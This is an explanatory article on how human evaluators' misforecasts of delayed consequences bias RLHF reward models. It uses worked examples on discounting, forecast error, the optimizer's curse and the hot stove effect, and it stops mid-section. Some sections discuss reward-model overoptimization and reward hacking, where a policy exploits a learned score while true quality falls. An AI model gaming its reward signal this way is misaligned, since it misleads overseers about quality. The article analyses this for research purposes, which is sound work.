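# Flawed human feedback: how misjudging the consequences of actions limits learning from human evaluations

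## How human judgments become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their behaviour. Developers use it when they cannot define good behaviour in advance. For example, nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can read two answers and say which they prefer. RLHF turns many such judgments into a score, and training adjusts the system to raise that score. ChatGPT made the method famous, and the large AI companies still use human judgments to build their models.

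Much of what makes an action good or bad happens after the action. Someone who judges it before its consequences are known has to guess them, and the guess goes into the training data as part of the judgment.

### Reward, return and the value of an action

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical scores. A young apple tree is enough to explain it. In the tree's first spring the gardener can strip off the blossom. She loses that year's apples, but the tree grows more root and branch and bears better later. Or she can leave the blossom alone and have a few apples in autumn. Suppose the harvests, in kilograms, run like this (the figures are invented, and assume that she looks after the tree as well as she can from the second year on):

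| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Return, γ = 1 | Return, γ = 0.9 | Return, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strip the blossom | 0 | 6 | 10 | 16 | 13.5 | 5.5 |
| Leave it | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 | 10.65 | 6.25 |

Each year's harvest is a *reward*, the number a learner receives for one step. The gardener's rule for deciding what to do with a tree in a given condition is her *policy*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the whole course of action, usually with later rewards counting for less. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard definition, which multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

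return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With no discounting (γ = 1), stripping the blossom is better by four kilograms. It is still better at γ = 0.9, equal to leaving the blossom at exactly 0.6, and worse at 0.5. So two gardeners can agree about everything the tree will do and still disagree about whether to strip the blossom, because one of them cares less about apples in year three.

The *action value*, Q*, is the expected return from taking an action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. At γ = 0.9, stripping has an action value of 13.5 and leaving has one of 10.65. (In a real garden, these would be averages over the possible effects of frost and pests.) An agent that knew Q* for every action could choose the action with the highest value without planning, because Q* already includes the later rewards. Choosing by the first year's reward alone would lead to the wrong action, since leaving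 yields three kilograms that year and stripping yields none. Immediate rewards are even less helpful in many tasks, where the reward is zero at every step until the last.

### From comparisons to a policy

RLHF took its standard form in 2017. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and players of Atari video games without ever showing the learner a score. Three processes ran side by side:

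1. The policy acted in the simulated world and produced stretches of behaviour.
2. The software picked pairs of short clips from that behaviour and sent them to a person, who chose the better clip, called a tie, or said that the two were impossible to compare.
3. A neural network, the *reward model*, learned to predict the person's choices. Its output then served as the reward for the policy in the first process.

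The reward model makes the method practical. A person could in principle score every action, but Kaufmann and colleagues point out that this would take enormous effort, training would stall while waiting for each score, and people find it hard to score consistently. In the 2017 experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the agent did, and the reward model scored the rest. Christiano and colleagues also found that people were much more consistent when comparing two clips than when giving a clip an absolute score.

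With 700 comparisons, the method came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward in the simulated robotics tasks. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which they had no reward function.

The sequence is much the same for chatbots. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, they have the language model write new answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards answers that score well. Here the language model is the policy, and its answers are the behaviour being judged.

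### The choice formula and what it takes for granted

A choice between two clips is not a number. To get from one to the other, the reward model needs an assumption about how people choose, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the returns of two behaviours, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

This is the logistic function of the difference in returns. When the returns are equal, the evaluator (the person whose judgments train the system) picks A half the time. When A is better by one unit, she picks it about 73% of the time, and when it is better by three units, about 95%. Adding ten to both returns doesn't change these probabilities, so the zero point of the learned scale is arbitrary. Fitting the reward model means searching for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable under this formula.

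The definition of R varies between papers. Kaufmann and colleagues define it as the discounted return of a whole course of action. Christiano and colleagues added up the rewards within the clip without discounting, which they noted models a person who does not care when things happen inside the clip. It is a separate question whether people who compare two clips judge only what is in them or also what they expect to follow.

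The formula allows for random mistakes. An evaluator who faces two nearly equal behaviours will often choose the worse one, and Christiano and colleagues added a further 10% chance that the person answers at random. With enough comparisons, these errors average out. But the formula does not allow for an evaluator who is wrong about what a behaviour leads to. It assumes that her choices track R, the behaviour's true return, which they can do only if she knows the consequences. The field calls the person who answers the comparisons an "oracle". Kaufmann and colleagues remark that researchers "tacitly" assume that the function they learn from such choices leads to the same best policy as the true reward.

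Back in the garden, suppose two neighbours say in spring whether they would rather have the stripped tree or the one in flower. Both care only about apples and discount at 0.9. The first neighbour knows fruit trees. She expects a return of 13.5 from the stripped tree and 10.65 from the one in flower, a difference of 2.85, so by the formula she prefers the stripped tree about 95% of the time. The second neighbour thinks stripping removes the first crop and has no other effect. He expects harvests of 0, 4 and 5 kilograms from the stripped tree, a return of 7.65 against 10.65 for the one in flower, so he prefers the stripped tree about 5% of the time.

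A reward model trained on the second neighbour's choices will rank stripping three kilograms below leaving the blossom on. Asking him more often, or asking a thousand people who share his belief, makes the estimate more precise but does not correct it. His values are fine and his forecast is wrong, but his choices reflect both, so the mistake can't be identified from the choices alone. Someone who understood fruit trees perfectly well but cared little about later harvests could make the same ones.

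### When the result comes later

How much it matters that people misjudge the consequences of actions depends on how soon those consequences show. In the 2017 experiments, contractors could see almost at once whether the robot was upright or on its back. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and the average comparison took three to five seconds.

Even there, the human evaluators did a little forecasting. In the racing game Enduro, the agent has to overtake other cars, but a beginner pressing buttons at random rarely manages this, so it learns very little from the game's own score. The evaluators tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, which meant giving credit for what a move was likely to lead to. Their forecasts were right, and the resulting agent beat one that learned from the real score. An agent can therefore learn faster from ratings that contain good forecasts than from the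 bare facts. On another game, Qbert, the agent that learned from real people never got past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that the short clips were too confusing to judge.

Suppose a student with an exam in June asks a chatbot in January for help with an essay. One reply is a finished essay, and the other is a set of questions that would get her to write it herself. An evaluator can judge the style, accuracy and tone of both replies by reading them, but can only estimate how each would affect what the student can write on her own in June. An evaluator who doesn't think about that effect gives a rating that implicitly assumes it is the same for both replies.

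The usual mathematical description of RLHF has the same gap. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the feedback as a function of the human, the example the human sees, and random noise. What happens after the example is not an input, so it can influence the rating only through what the human expects. Casper and colleagues accordingly stress that a reward model learns what people approve of, which need not be what is good. They also note that long conversations cost more to evaluate than short ones, so developers with finite budgets must trade the length of what evaluators see against the number of judgments they collect, which adds pressure to keep examples short.

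One strong practical reason to collect ratings before anyone knows the consequences is that the policy changes during training and the feedback has to keep up. Christiano and colleagues tried fitting the reward model only on comparisons from the beginning of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to very long rallies. They concluded that human feedback has to alternate with training rather than come all at the start. A rating that arrives five months late describes a policy that the developers have probably long since replaced.

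### Human ratings in 2026

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) summarises the recipe for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, as a single sequence: human demonstrations, then a reward model fitted to human comparisons, then reinforcement learning against the reward model. By 2026 many developers were training separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields and merging them into one. In the November 2026 version of his textbook, Lambert writes that RLHF "is now just one piece of post-training", which covers everything developers do to a language model after its first long pass over text.

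Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* gives simple examples. If the task is to add up the primes below 20, a program compares the answer with 77. If the task is to write a function for the Fibonacci numbers, a program runs it and checks that the tenth is 55. No one can check an explanation of opportunity cost that way. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes choosing automatic checks over RLHF because every training task had an unambiguous test, which avoided the need for a reward model and the noise it brings. Automatic checking has not replaced human preferences, though. Lambert notes that reasoning models, the ones that learn most from checkable tasks, still go through large amounts of RLHF.

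Feedback also comes from AI models. For open-ended tasks, developers now often write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and have a language model score each answer against it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the drawback of this method as a strong dependence on the quality of the judge. A training stage named for human feedback can also leave out human judgment. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, "RLHF" means training against a reward model that other people had already published. The developers took their prompts from a well-known collection of human comparisons but did not use the human choices in the training itself.

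The largest laboratories still report using human input, in general terms. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that the company pays workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Google's July 2026 summary of the training data for Gemini lists human-preference data, instruction data and reinforcement learning data, as does Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* from November 2025. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is less specific about ratings. It lists users' interactions with products such as ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, subject to opt-outs, as well as AI-generated data and examples of office work made with experienced professionals. None of these documents gives proportions, so it is hard to tell how much of a current model's behaviour comes from people choosing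 between two answers.

Automatic checks now handle many of the tasks whose results are visible as soon as the answer is given. This suggests that people, and the models that stand in for them, are left with more of the tasks whose results appear later, such as advice, teaching and long projects. An AI judge that reads the two replies to the student in January has no more information about June than a human evaluator does, so it also has to predict the outcome.

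## What over- and underestimation are, and why they do different damage

The claim that mistaken forecasts in ratings damage training rests on four premises:

1. How good an action is depends partly on its later effects.
2. Evaluators rate the action before they see those effects.
3. Their forecasts of the effects err systematically, in the same direction again and again.
4. Training fits the system to the ratings.

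If all four hold, the system learns the evaluators' mistakes along with their values.

The first two premises hold for the student who asks for essay help in January and sits her exam in June. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, point out that a single step towards a long-term goal may bring no immediate benefit and may even do short-term harm. They use the term "prejudgement" for the way experts usually rate AI systems. For example, an expert decides whether a health assistant's advice is good, but no one measures its effect on anyone's health. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) similarly argues that one-off judgments during a conversation can mislead when the consequences arrive late.

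An *on-the-spot rating* is one the evaluator gives before she knows the consequences. In the terms of *RLHS* (2025), it reflects the utility she expects under her own prediction of the future. The next section takes up the psychological question of whether such predictions err systematically.

The fourth premise is true by construction, since RLHF fits a reward model to the ratings and then a policy to the reward model. In the procedure Casper and colleagues describe, both steps usually include an extra term that limits how far the result can stray, which keeps the fit from being perfect. But neither step can distinguish a sound judgment from a forecast that later turns out wrong.

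Even if all four premises hold, a mistaken forecast may do no damage, because it changes what the system does only if it changes which action gets the highest estimate. So the size of a mistake matters less than how much it differs across actions.

### Forecast error

The *forecast error* for an action a in a situation s is

forecast error = Q̂(s, a) − Q*(s, a).

Q* is the true action value, and Q̂ is the evaluator's estimate of it. The evaluator *overestimates* an action when Q̂ is higher than Q* and *underestimates* it when Q̂ is lower. Q* is an average over everything that might happen, so a bad result can follow a correct estimate. For example, a gardener who strips the blossom from her young apple tree has not misjudged anything if a freak frost then kills the tree.

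In everyday speech, people also underestimate risks, costs and side effects. There the word refers to the size of an effect, and someone who underestimates a harm *over*estimates the action that causes it:

| | The later effect is a benefit | The later effect is a harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator thinks the effect smaller than it is** | Action underestimated: a pupil gives a poor mark to a hard exercise that would have taught her a lot | Action overestimated: a manager approves a shortcut and misses what it will cost next year |
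| **Evaluator thinks the effect larger than it is** | Action overestimated: a firm pays for a course that teaches its staff very little | Action underestimated: a patient refuses a useful drug because he exaggerates its side effects |

So if people underestimate long-term consequences, as is often said, training could push a system towards an action or away from it, depending on whether the consequences are good or bad.

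AI judges make errors of this kind too. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated household in which an agent has to, for example, put a heated mug on a side table. The agent is standing at the table with a cold mug. It can put the mug down at once, which looks like progress but fails the task, or walk away to the microwave first. Six AI models judged whether the first step had helped in runs that went on to succeed from situations like this one. One of them, JEV, gave these steps an average score of 0.41 out of 1 when it saw the run only up to that step, and 0.59 when it saw the whole run. The other five models also gave higher scores when they saw the whole run.

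Some of that rise might come from JEV scoring every step higher, since a complete run contains strong hints that the task succeeded. Liu and colleagues checked for this in a larger set of runs. Given the whole run, JEV scored steps that completed part of the task 0.36 higher than steps that changed nothing, so it was not just giving every step a high score.

### Other faults in ratings

Forecast errors are easy to confuse with other problems that need different remedies. Asking what would change the evaluator's rating helps tell them apart.

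If an evaluator's answers are noisy, asking her again will fix the problem, because repeated answers scatter around her real opinion. If she is careless, she needs more time or better pay. Casper and colleagues note that companies often pay evaluators per example, which rewards cutting corners. If she wants something different from what the developers want, learning the action's consequences won't change her mind. An evaluator with a forecast error gives the same rating each time, even after careful thought, but changes it when she learns what the action typically leads to.

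Evaluators make some mistakes even when they have unlimited time and don't have to predict anything. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries, although they could take as long as they liked and everything they needed was on the page. In other cases, evaluators lack information because they saw only part of what the system had done, a problem covered in its own section below.

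In practice the categories overlap. A tired evaluator probably thinks less about long-term consequences than a rested one, so carelessness can make forecasts err in a consistent direction.

### A patch and a repair

Suppose a company's software has a fault that an AI agent can fix in two ways. A quick patch is worth +2 now, because it gets the program running again, and −5 later, because it causes new faults. A thorough repair is worth −1 now, because it takes a morning's work, and +4 later. For simplicity, later effects count in full, so the patch has a true value of −3 and the repair a true value of +3.

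The evaluator sees the immediate effects correctly but takes in only a share w of the later ones. Her estimates are

patch: 2 − 5w  repair: −1 + 4w.

She prefers the patch when 2 − 5w is greater than −1 + 4w, which is when w is below one third. At w = 0.2 the figures are:

| | Now | Later | True value | Her estimate | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick patch | +2 | −5 | −3 | +1 | +4 |
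| Thorough repair | −1 | +4 | +3 | −0.2 | −3.2 |

She left out 80% of the later effect in both rows, which produced an overestimate for the patch and an underestimate for the repair. Each error is the omitted part with its sign reversed, so it is 0.8 × 5 = 4 for the patch and −0.8 × 4 = −3.2 for the repair. She cares about next year as much as anyone. If w measured how much she cared, the same numbers would reflect a difference in values, and there would be no error to correct.

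Under the Bradley–Terry formula from the previous section, an evaluator with these estimates picks the patch about 77% of the time. An evaluator who foresaw every consequence would pick it about once in 400 comparisons.

Now suppose that she is also an optimist and adds ten points to everything. Her forecast errors are now enormous, but the formula depends only on the difference between the estimates, so her choices stay the same. An equal error on every option in a situation does no harm to the choice between them. (It can matter if training treats each rating as a reward and adds the ratings up over many steps, because the system may then seek out situations in which evaluators are generous. The section on what a rating stands for deals with that.)

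The difference between the errors does the harm. The repair is truly better by 6, but the evaluator's errors, +4 for the patch and −3.2 for the repair, differ by 7.2, which is enough to reverse the order. Neither error would have been enough alone. The repair would still rank higher if she misjudged only the patch (+1 for the patch, +3 for the repair) or only the repair (−3 for the patch, −0.2 for the repair). It would also rank higher if she took in half of the later effects, although her errors would still be +2.5 and −2.

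### How much the errors can cost

The usual measure of the damage is the *loss*, which is the true return of the best policy minus the true return of the learned policy. The loss has a simple upper limit if the estimates are never wrong by more than e in either direction, for any action in any situation, and the system always takes the action with the highest estimate.

At a single decision, the worst that can happen is that the best action looks e worse than it is while a rival looks e better. The rival can then win although it is up to 2e worse. If this happens at every step, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before it, the total is 2e + 2eγ + 2eγ² + …, which adds up to

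loss ≤ 2e / (1 − γ).

Singh and Yee (1994) proved this in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, building on an earlier result by the control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas. If no estimate is off by more than one point, the loss is at most 4 at γ = 0.5, 20 at γ = 0.9, and 200 at γ = 0.99. The evaluator is equally accurate in all three cases, but the limit is higher when the future counts for more because a mistake can matter at more decisions.

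In the software company, e is 4. For one fault the limit is therefore 8, and the actual loss from choosing the patch is 6. If the agent faces a new fault of the same kind every month and γ is 0.9, the limit is 80 and the actual loss is 60.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks. It depends on the largest error anywhere, so an evaluator who is nearly always right but badly wrong about one rare situation gets a poor guarantee for everything. Singh and Yee acknowledge that calculating e requires knowing the true values. They also warn that a policy with a small loss may not be close to succeeding. Suppose the only reward is one point for reaching a goal 20 steps away, and γ is 0.5. From the start, the goal is worth about a millionth of a point, so a policy that never reaches it has almost no loss.

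### Why more ratings cure noise but not bias

We can model each rating as the sum of the true value, a bias that evaluators share, and noise that differs from rating to rating. Averaging N ratings divides the typical size of the noise by the square root of N. If the noise is typically 3 points, it shrinks to 1 point with nine ratings and to 0.1 points with 900, but a shared bias of 4 points stays at 4 points however many ratings we average.

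With comparisons, adding evaluators can make the result worse. An evaluator who accounts for only a fifth of the later effects chooses the patch, the worse option, 77% of the time and gets the right answer otherwise only by luck. If eleven such evaluators vote independently, the majority chooses the patch about 98% of the time, because the lucky votes are usually outnumbered.

Pooling does help if people are wrong in different ways. If one evaluator is too hopeful about patches and another is too gloomy, their average may be close to the truth. Pooling helps less the more similar their misconceptions are, and Casper and colleagues list common misconceptions and shared cognitive biases among the things that affect the quality of ratings. In their example, evaluators who had to pick text that met certain constraints tended to favour evasive, uninformative answers.

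### Overestimated actions get chosen

Singh and Yee's limit is the same for over- and underestimates, but the two lead to different kinds of trouble.

Suppose a system takes whichever of 100 actions an evaluator rates highest. If she overestimates any one of the 99 inferior actions by enough, the system takes it. If she underestimates one of those 99, the choice doesn't change, because the system wasn't going to take that action anyway. An underestimate matters only when it falls on the best action, and then the system takes the second best. If the true values follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), the best of 100 actions is worth about 2.5 on average and the second best about 2.15. Underestimating only the best action therefore reduces the value of the chosen action by about 0.35, while overestimating a random action enough for the system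 to take it reduces that value by about 2.5.

Choosing the option with the highest estimate favours options that have been overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens even when the estimates are unbiased, too high as often as too low. If three projects are equally valuable and each is estimated with a normal error of standard deviation 1, the highest estimate will be too high by 0.85 on average. The effect is weaker when one option is clearly better than the others. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting an error in the article's simulation, reported that the chosen project's estimate exceeds its true value by an average of 0.54 when the projects' true values are one point apart, and 0.21 when they are two points apart. The best project is chosen 73% of the time in the first case and 92% in the second.

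The same thing happens in reinforcement learning, where a learner repeatedly takes the highest of several estimated action values. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed equally good actions whose estimation errors are spread evenly between −e and +e. With five such actions, the highest estimate is too high by two thirds of e on average. The learner then uses that inflated estimate to value the previous step, so errors can build up along a chain of decisions.

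Now return to the 100 actions and give each estimate a random error with standard deviation 1, as large as the differences in true value. The estimates are then more spread out than the true values, by a factor of √2, and the highest is about 2.5 × √2 ≈ 3.5. How much of that is real? For normal errors that have nothing to do with the true value, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula. With both averages at zero it becomes

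expected true value = estimate × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)).

The two variances are equal here, so half of the estimate is real and half is luck:

| Actions to choose from | The winner looks worth | The winner is worth | The best action is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Considering more options increases the disappointment, but it also increases the true value of the chosen option, so under these assumptions a wider search is always worthwhile.

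Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which reduces each estimate according to how unreliable it is. In the table, this halves every estimate, so the 3.5 becomes 1.8 and nobody is disappointed. But the ranking stays the same, and so do the choice and the loss. The correction can change the choice only when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose one action has an estimate of 3 with an error variance of 1, and another has an estimate of 2 with an error variance of 0.25. The correction changes these estimates to 1.5 and 1.6, so the second action wins. This protects against choosing an action whose estimate is high by chance. It also puts unfamiliar actions at a disadvantage, since people's estimates of those are usually the least reliable.

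### When searching harder makes things worse

The table depends on two assumptions: the errors are normal, and they are independent of the true values.

Suppose instead that the evaluator is exactly right about 99 of the 100 actions and overestimates the remaining one, picked at random, by 50 points. That action is chosen because it looks worth about 50, but on average it is worth 0, the same as an action picked at random. Errors like this are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that huge ones are rare but far more common than under a normal curve. (Formally, the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.) In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a result about actions whose estimates exceed a threshold. If the errors are independent of the true values and heavy-tailed enough compared with them, the expected true value of those actions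 approaches the average for all actions as the threshold rises, because an extremely high estimate is almost certainly the result of one extreme error. If the errors are independent but have light enough tails, and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value keeps rising instead.

Kwa and colleagues then used two reward models to score tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous result on random text. That is reassuring about those models, but it doesn't show whether the errors in people's forecasts are also light-tailed. An evaluator who judges everyday advice well but occasionally approves something disastrous has heavy-tailed errors, and a few thousand ratings might not include any of those disastrous approvals.

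Kwa and colleagues also say that independence probably fails in practice. It clearly fails for forecast errors, because an evaluator who neglects later effects makes errors that depend on what those effects are. Suppose each of the 100 actions has an immediate effect with standard deviation 1 and a later effect with standard deviation 2, and the two have a correlation of −0.8. Most of the actions are now patches or repairs. An evaluator who counts only a fifth of each later effect will, on average, choose an action that looks worth about 1.8 but is worth about −0.4. Choosing at random would give an average of 0. With more actions to choose from, her choice gets even worse, because she finds patches that look even better.

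### Pushing against a learned score

RLHF searches for behaviour that a reward model scores highly, but the reward model makes errors of its own. *Overoptimization* occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the behaviour falls.

Gao and colleagues measured it. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a large reward model, the "gold" model, took the place of people and its scores counted as the truth. It labelled 100,000 comparisons. Smaller reward models learned from these labels, and the researchers then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The gold score first rose and then fell. When the method was to write n answers and keep the one with the highest score, the gold score followed the curve

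gold score = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally write, and α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance all the gains have gone. The researchers fitted it on selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted what happened with up to 60,000.

More comparisons gave better results and less overoptimization, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than guessing. Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal errors cannot explain the fall, because under those errors the winner's true value never goes down. Some of the reward models' errors must therefore have been of a worse kind.

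This experiment involved no human error, because the gold model was right by definition. Real evaluators would add forecast errors, which a perfect reward model would reproduce exactly and fresh ratings from the same people would confirm. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows overoptimization, with smaller gains each time. It also reports overoptimization in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, and in systems that only select among finished answers.

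The returns from extra comparisons diminish quickly even without bias. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the true gain from M comparisons grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of M, if the policy is allowed to move far enough from its starting point to use them. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore multiplies the gain by about 1.4. They proved this for a simplified model and tested it with up to 300,000 comparisons, where the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. They liken the process to picking the best of a series of normal draws, as in the table above. Their labels are sometimes noisy but never systematically wrong, so the formula describes what developers can hope for from evaluators with no forecasting bias.

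In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises a fixed, imperfect score for outcomes. They assume that the current world, though far from ideal, is much better than what a highly skilled agent would produce by pursuing an arbitrary goal. Under these conditions, a very capable agent does worse than one that acts at random, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. A less capable agent with the same score can do a lot of good. The errors in this model are in how outcomes are valued, not in how they are predicted, but the mechanism is the same, because a stronger search finds more of the places where the score is wrong.

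### Underestimated actions drop out

Training makes a system less likely to take an action that received a low rating. Evaluators then see fewer examples of that action, so if it was good, there are fewer chances for anyone to find out.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one. They showed that any learner who repeats what has worked will be biased against options that at first look worse than they are.

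A learner who drops whatever seems worse will keep testing the options she overestimates but never return to the ones she underestimates, so only her overestimates get corrected. Suppose a cook tries a new recipe that is on average half a point better than her usual one, but the results vary from evening to evening with a standard deviation of 1. She makes it once and keeps it only if it beats the usual dish. There is a 31% chance that she has a bad evening and gives up the better recipe for good. If the new recipe is half a point worse, there is also a 31% chance that she has a good evening and keeps it. But then she goes on cooking it, and after 25 dinners its average will almost certainly show that it is worse.

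If the new recipe's results vary twice as much, the chance of wrongly giving it up rises to 40%. This fits Denrell and March's finding that such learning is biased against risky and novel alternatives in particular. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners who keep trying an option they think is inferior, but less often. This is closer to RLHF, where an action that has become rare still occurs occasionally.

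The cook tastes the dinner, but a system that learns from on-the-spot ratings gets no feedback on how its choice turns out. Each time it chooses the patch, it receives the evaluator's +1 and never the −5, so repetition does not correct the overestimate. Someone outside the training loop has to notice the damage. With patches that may well happen, because faulty software produces complaints that developers can trace to the agent's habits. Overestimates tend to do more damage per mistake, but they leave evidence. Nobody complains about a thorough repair that the agent never made, so underestimates can go unnoticed for years.

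The obvious remedy is to try unpromising actions on purpose. Denrell and March note the drawback that a learner who is slow to give up on options will also stick longer with those that really are bad.

### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game looked so odd that professional commentators took it for a mistake. Hassabis (2026) recounts in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place to win the game. According to Google Arts & Culture, AlphaGo had calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose that move.

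If experts had rated AlphaGo's moves as it made them, training would have pushed the program away from this one. AlphaGo first learned from games between human experts, but it then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself and learned from which side won. Silver and Sutton conclude more generally that a system trained on prejudgement can only get so good, because it cannot discover strategies that its raters underappreciate.

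This is a hard case because the experts knew more about Go than almost anyone alive and were not being careless or short-sighted. Most moves that look like blunders to such people are blunders, so marking them all down may be right on average. The experts' forecast error could average zero across all such moves, and they would still have greatly underestimated Move 37. Neither collecting more ratings nor correcting a bias would have helped, because the experts lacked information about the next hundred moves.

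Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, agree that no human overseer could have predicted how good Move 37 was, but they point out that Go is unusual in having a perfectly specified reward, because the rules settle who has won. Where the measure of success might be faulty, a baffling strategy with a high score could be a brilliant discovery or a bad strategy that the measure scores wrongly, and people cannot in general tell which. This is a reason to keep using human judgments of each step rather than have AI systems learn only from results. An evaluator who gives low ratings to whatever she does not understand will miss some moves like Move 37, but she will also stop some strategies that only seem to work.

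## How well people foresee the effects of actions

The third premise in the previous section is that people's forecasts err systematically. These errors do damage only if they favour some kinds of action over others. Psychologists and economists have found many such errors, and also some people who mostly avoid them.

### Delayed effects

The Beer Distribution Game, developed at MIT to teach management, tests how people handle delay. Four players form a supply chain in which a retailer buys beer from a wholesaler, who buys from a distributor, who buys from a factory. Orders take several weeks to arrive, and the players may not talk to one another. Each week, players pay 50 cents for each case they have in stock and a dollar for each case they owe a buyer. The retailer's customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that.

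Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, analysed 11 games with 44 players, including MIT students and senior executives. He had collected 48 games but dropped those with serious bookkeeping errors. These errors were slightly more common in the worst-played games, so the remaining players were, if anything, better than average. Even so, their teams' costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule that used no more information than the players had. Demand rose once, by four cases, yet the factories' weekly orders climbed from four cases to an average peak of 32. The teams first ran out of beer and then built up far too much.

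To find out why, Sterman fitted a formula to each player's orders:

order = expected sales + α × (target − stock − β × beer already on order)

α is the share of any shortfall that the player tries to make up each week, and β is the share of the beer on its way that the player takes into account. The best value of β is 1, but the players averaged 0.34, and only five of the 44 took more than two thirds of the beer on its way into account.

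Suppose a player is 30 cases short, delivery takes three weeks, and she orders two thirds of the shortfall each week on top of her normal sales. If she ignores the cases she has already ordered, she orders 20 extra cases a week for three weeks, 60 in all. If she counts them, she orders 20, then about 7, then about 2. Sterman compares the first policy to a diner who orders another dinner each time the waiter passes because he is still hungry.

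An evaluator who thinks like this will overestimate the benefits of doing more and underestimate the benefits of waiting. Advice to give a new drug three more weeks to work will seem passive to her compared with advice to double the dose.

The players also misunderstood what had happened. When Sterman asked them afterwards to sketch customer demand, most drew a steep rise followed by a collapse. They blamed the customers for swings that the players themselves had caused, and many thought better demand forecasts would have saved them. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, tested something close to that idea by telling every player how demand was distributed, but the swings still grew along the chain.

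Fu and Gonzalez found that people who played the beer game repeatedly improved significantly, which counts against the view that people can't learn to manage delays. But those players saw the results of their orders before starting again, while someone who rates an AI system's answer moves on to the next one without seeing what came of the last.

### Growth, deadlines, temptation and feelings

People also badly underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every month is 4,096 times as large after a year, but a person who adds the first month's increase twelve times expects it to be 13 times as large. Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people in 1975 to continue such series by eye and reported that two thirds of a group would often give less than a tenth of the right answer. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand didn't help. An evaluator who makes this error rates an action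 too high if it starts a growing harm, as when programmers keep copying a piece of faulty code into new programs, and too low if it starts a growing benefit, such as savings.

The *planning fallacy* is the tendency to expect one's own projects to go faster than they do. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 56. Even when they imagined everything going as badly as it could, they predicted only 49. This tendency favours ambitious plans over modest ones, because the harm from a delay comes later. But Buehler and colleagues found that people underestimate their own completion times and not other people's. An evaluator judging how long an AI agent will take may therefore be fairly realistic. The risk is greater when she has to carry out the plan herself, such as a training schedule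 written by a chatbot.

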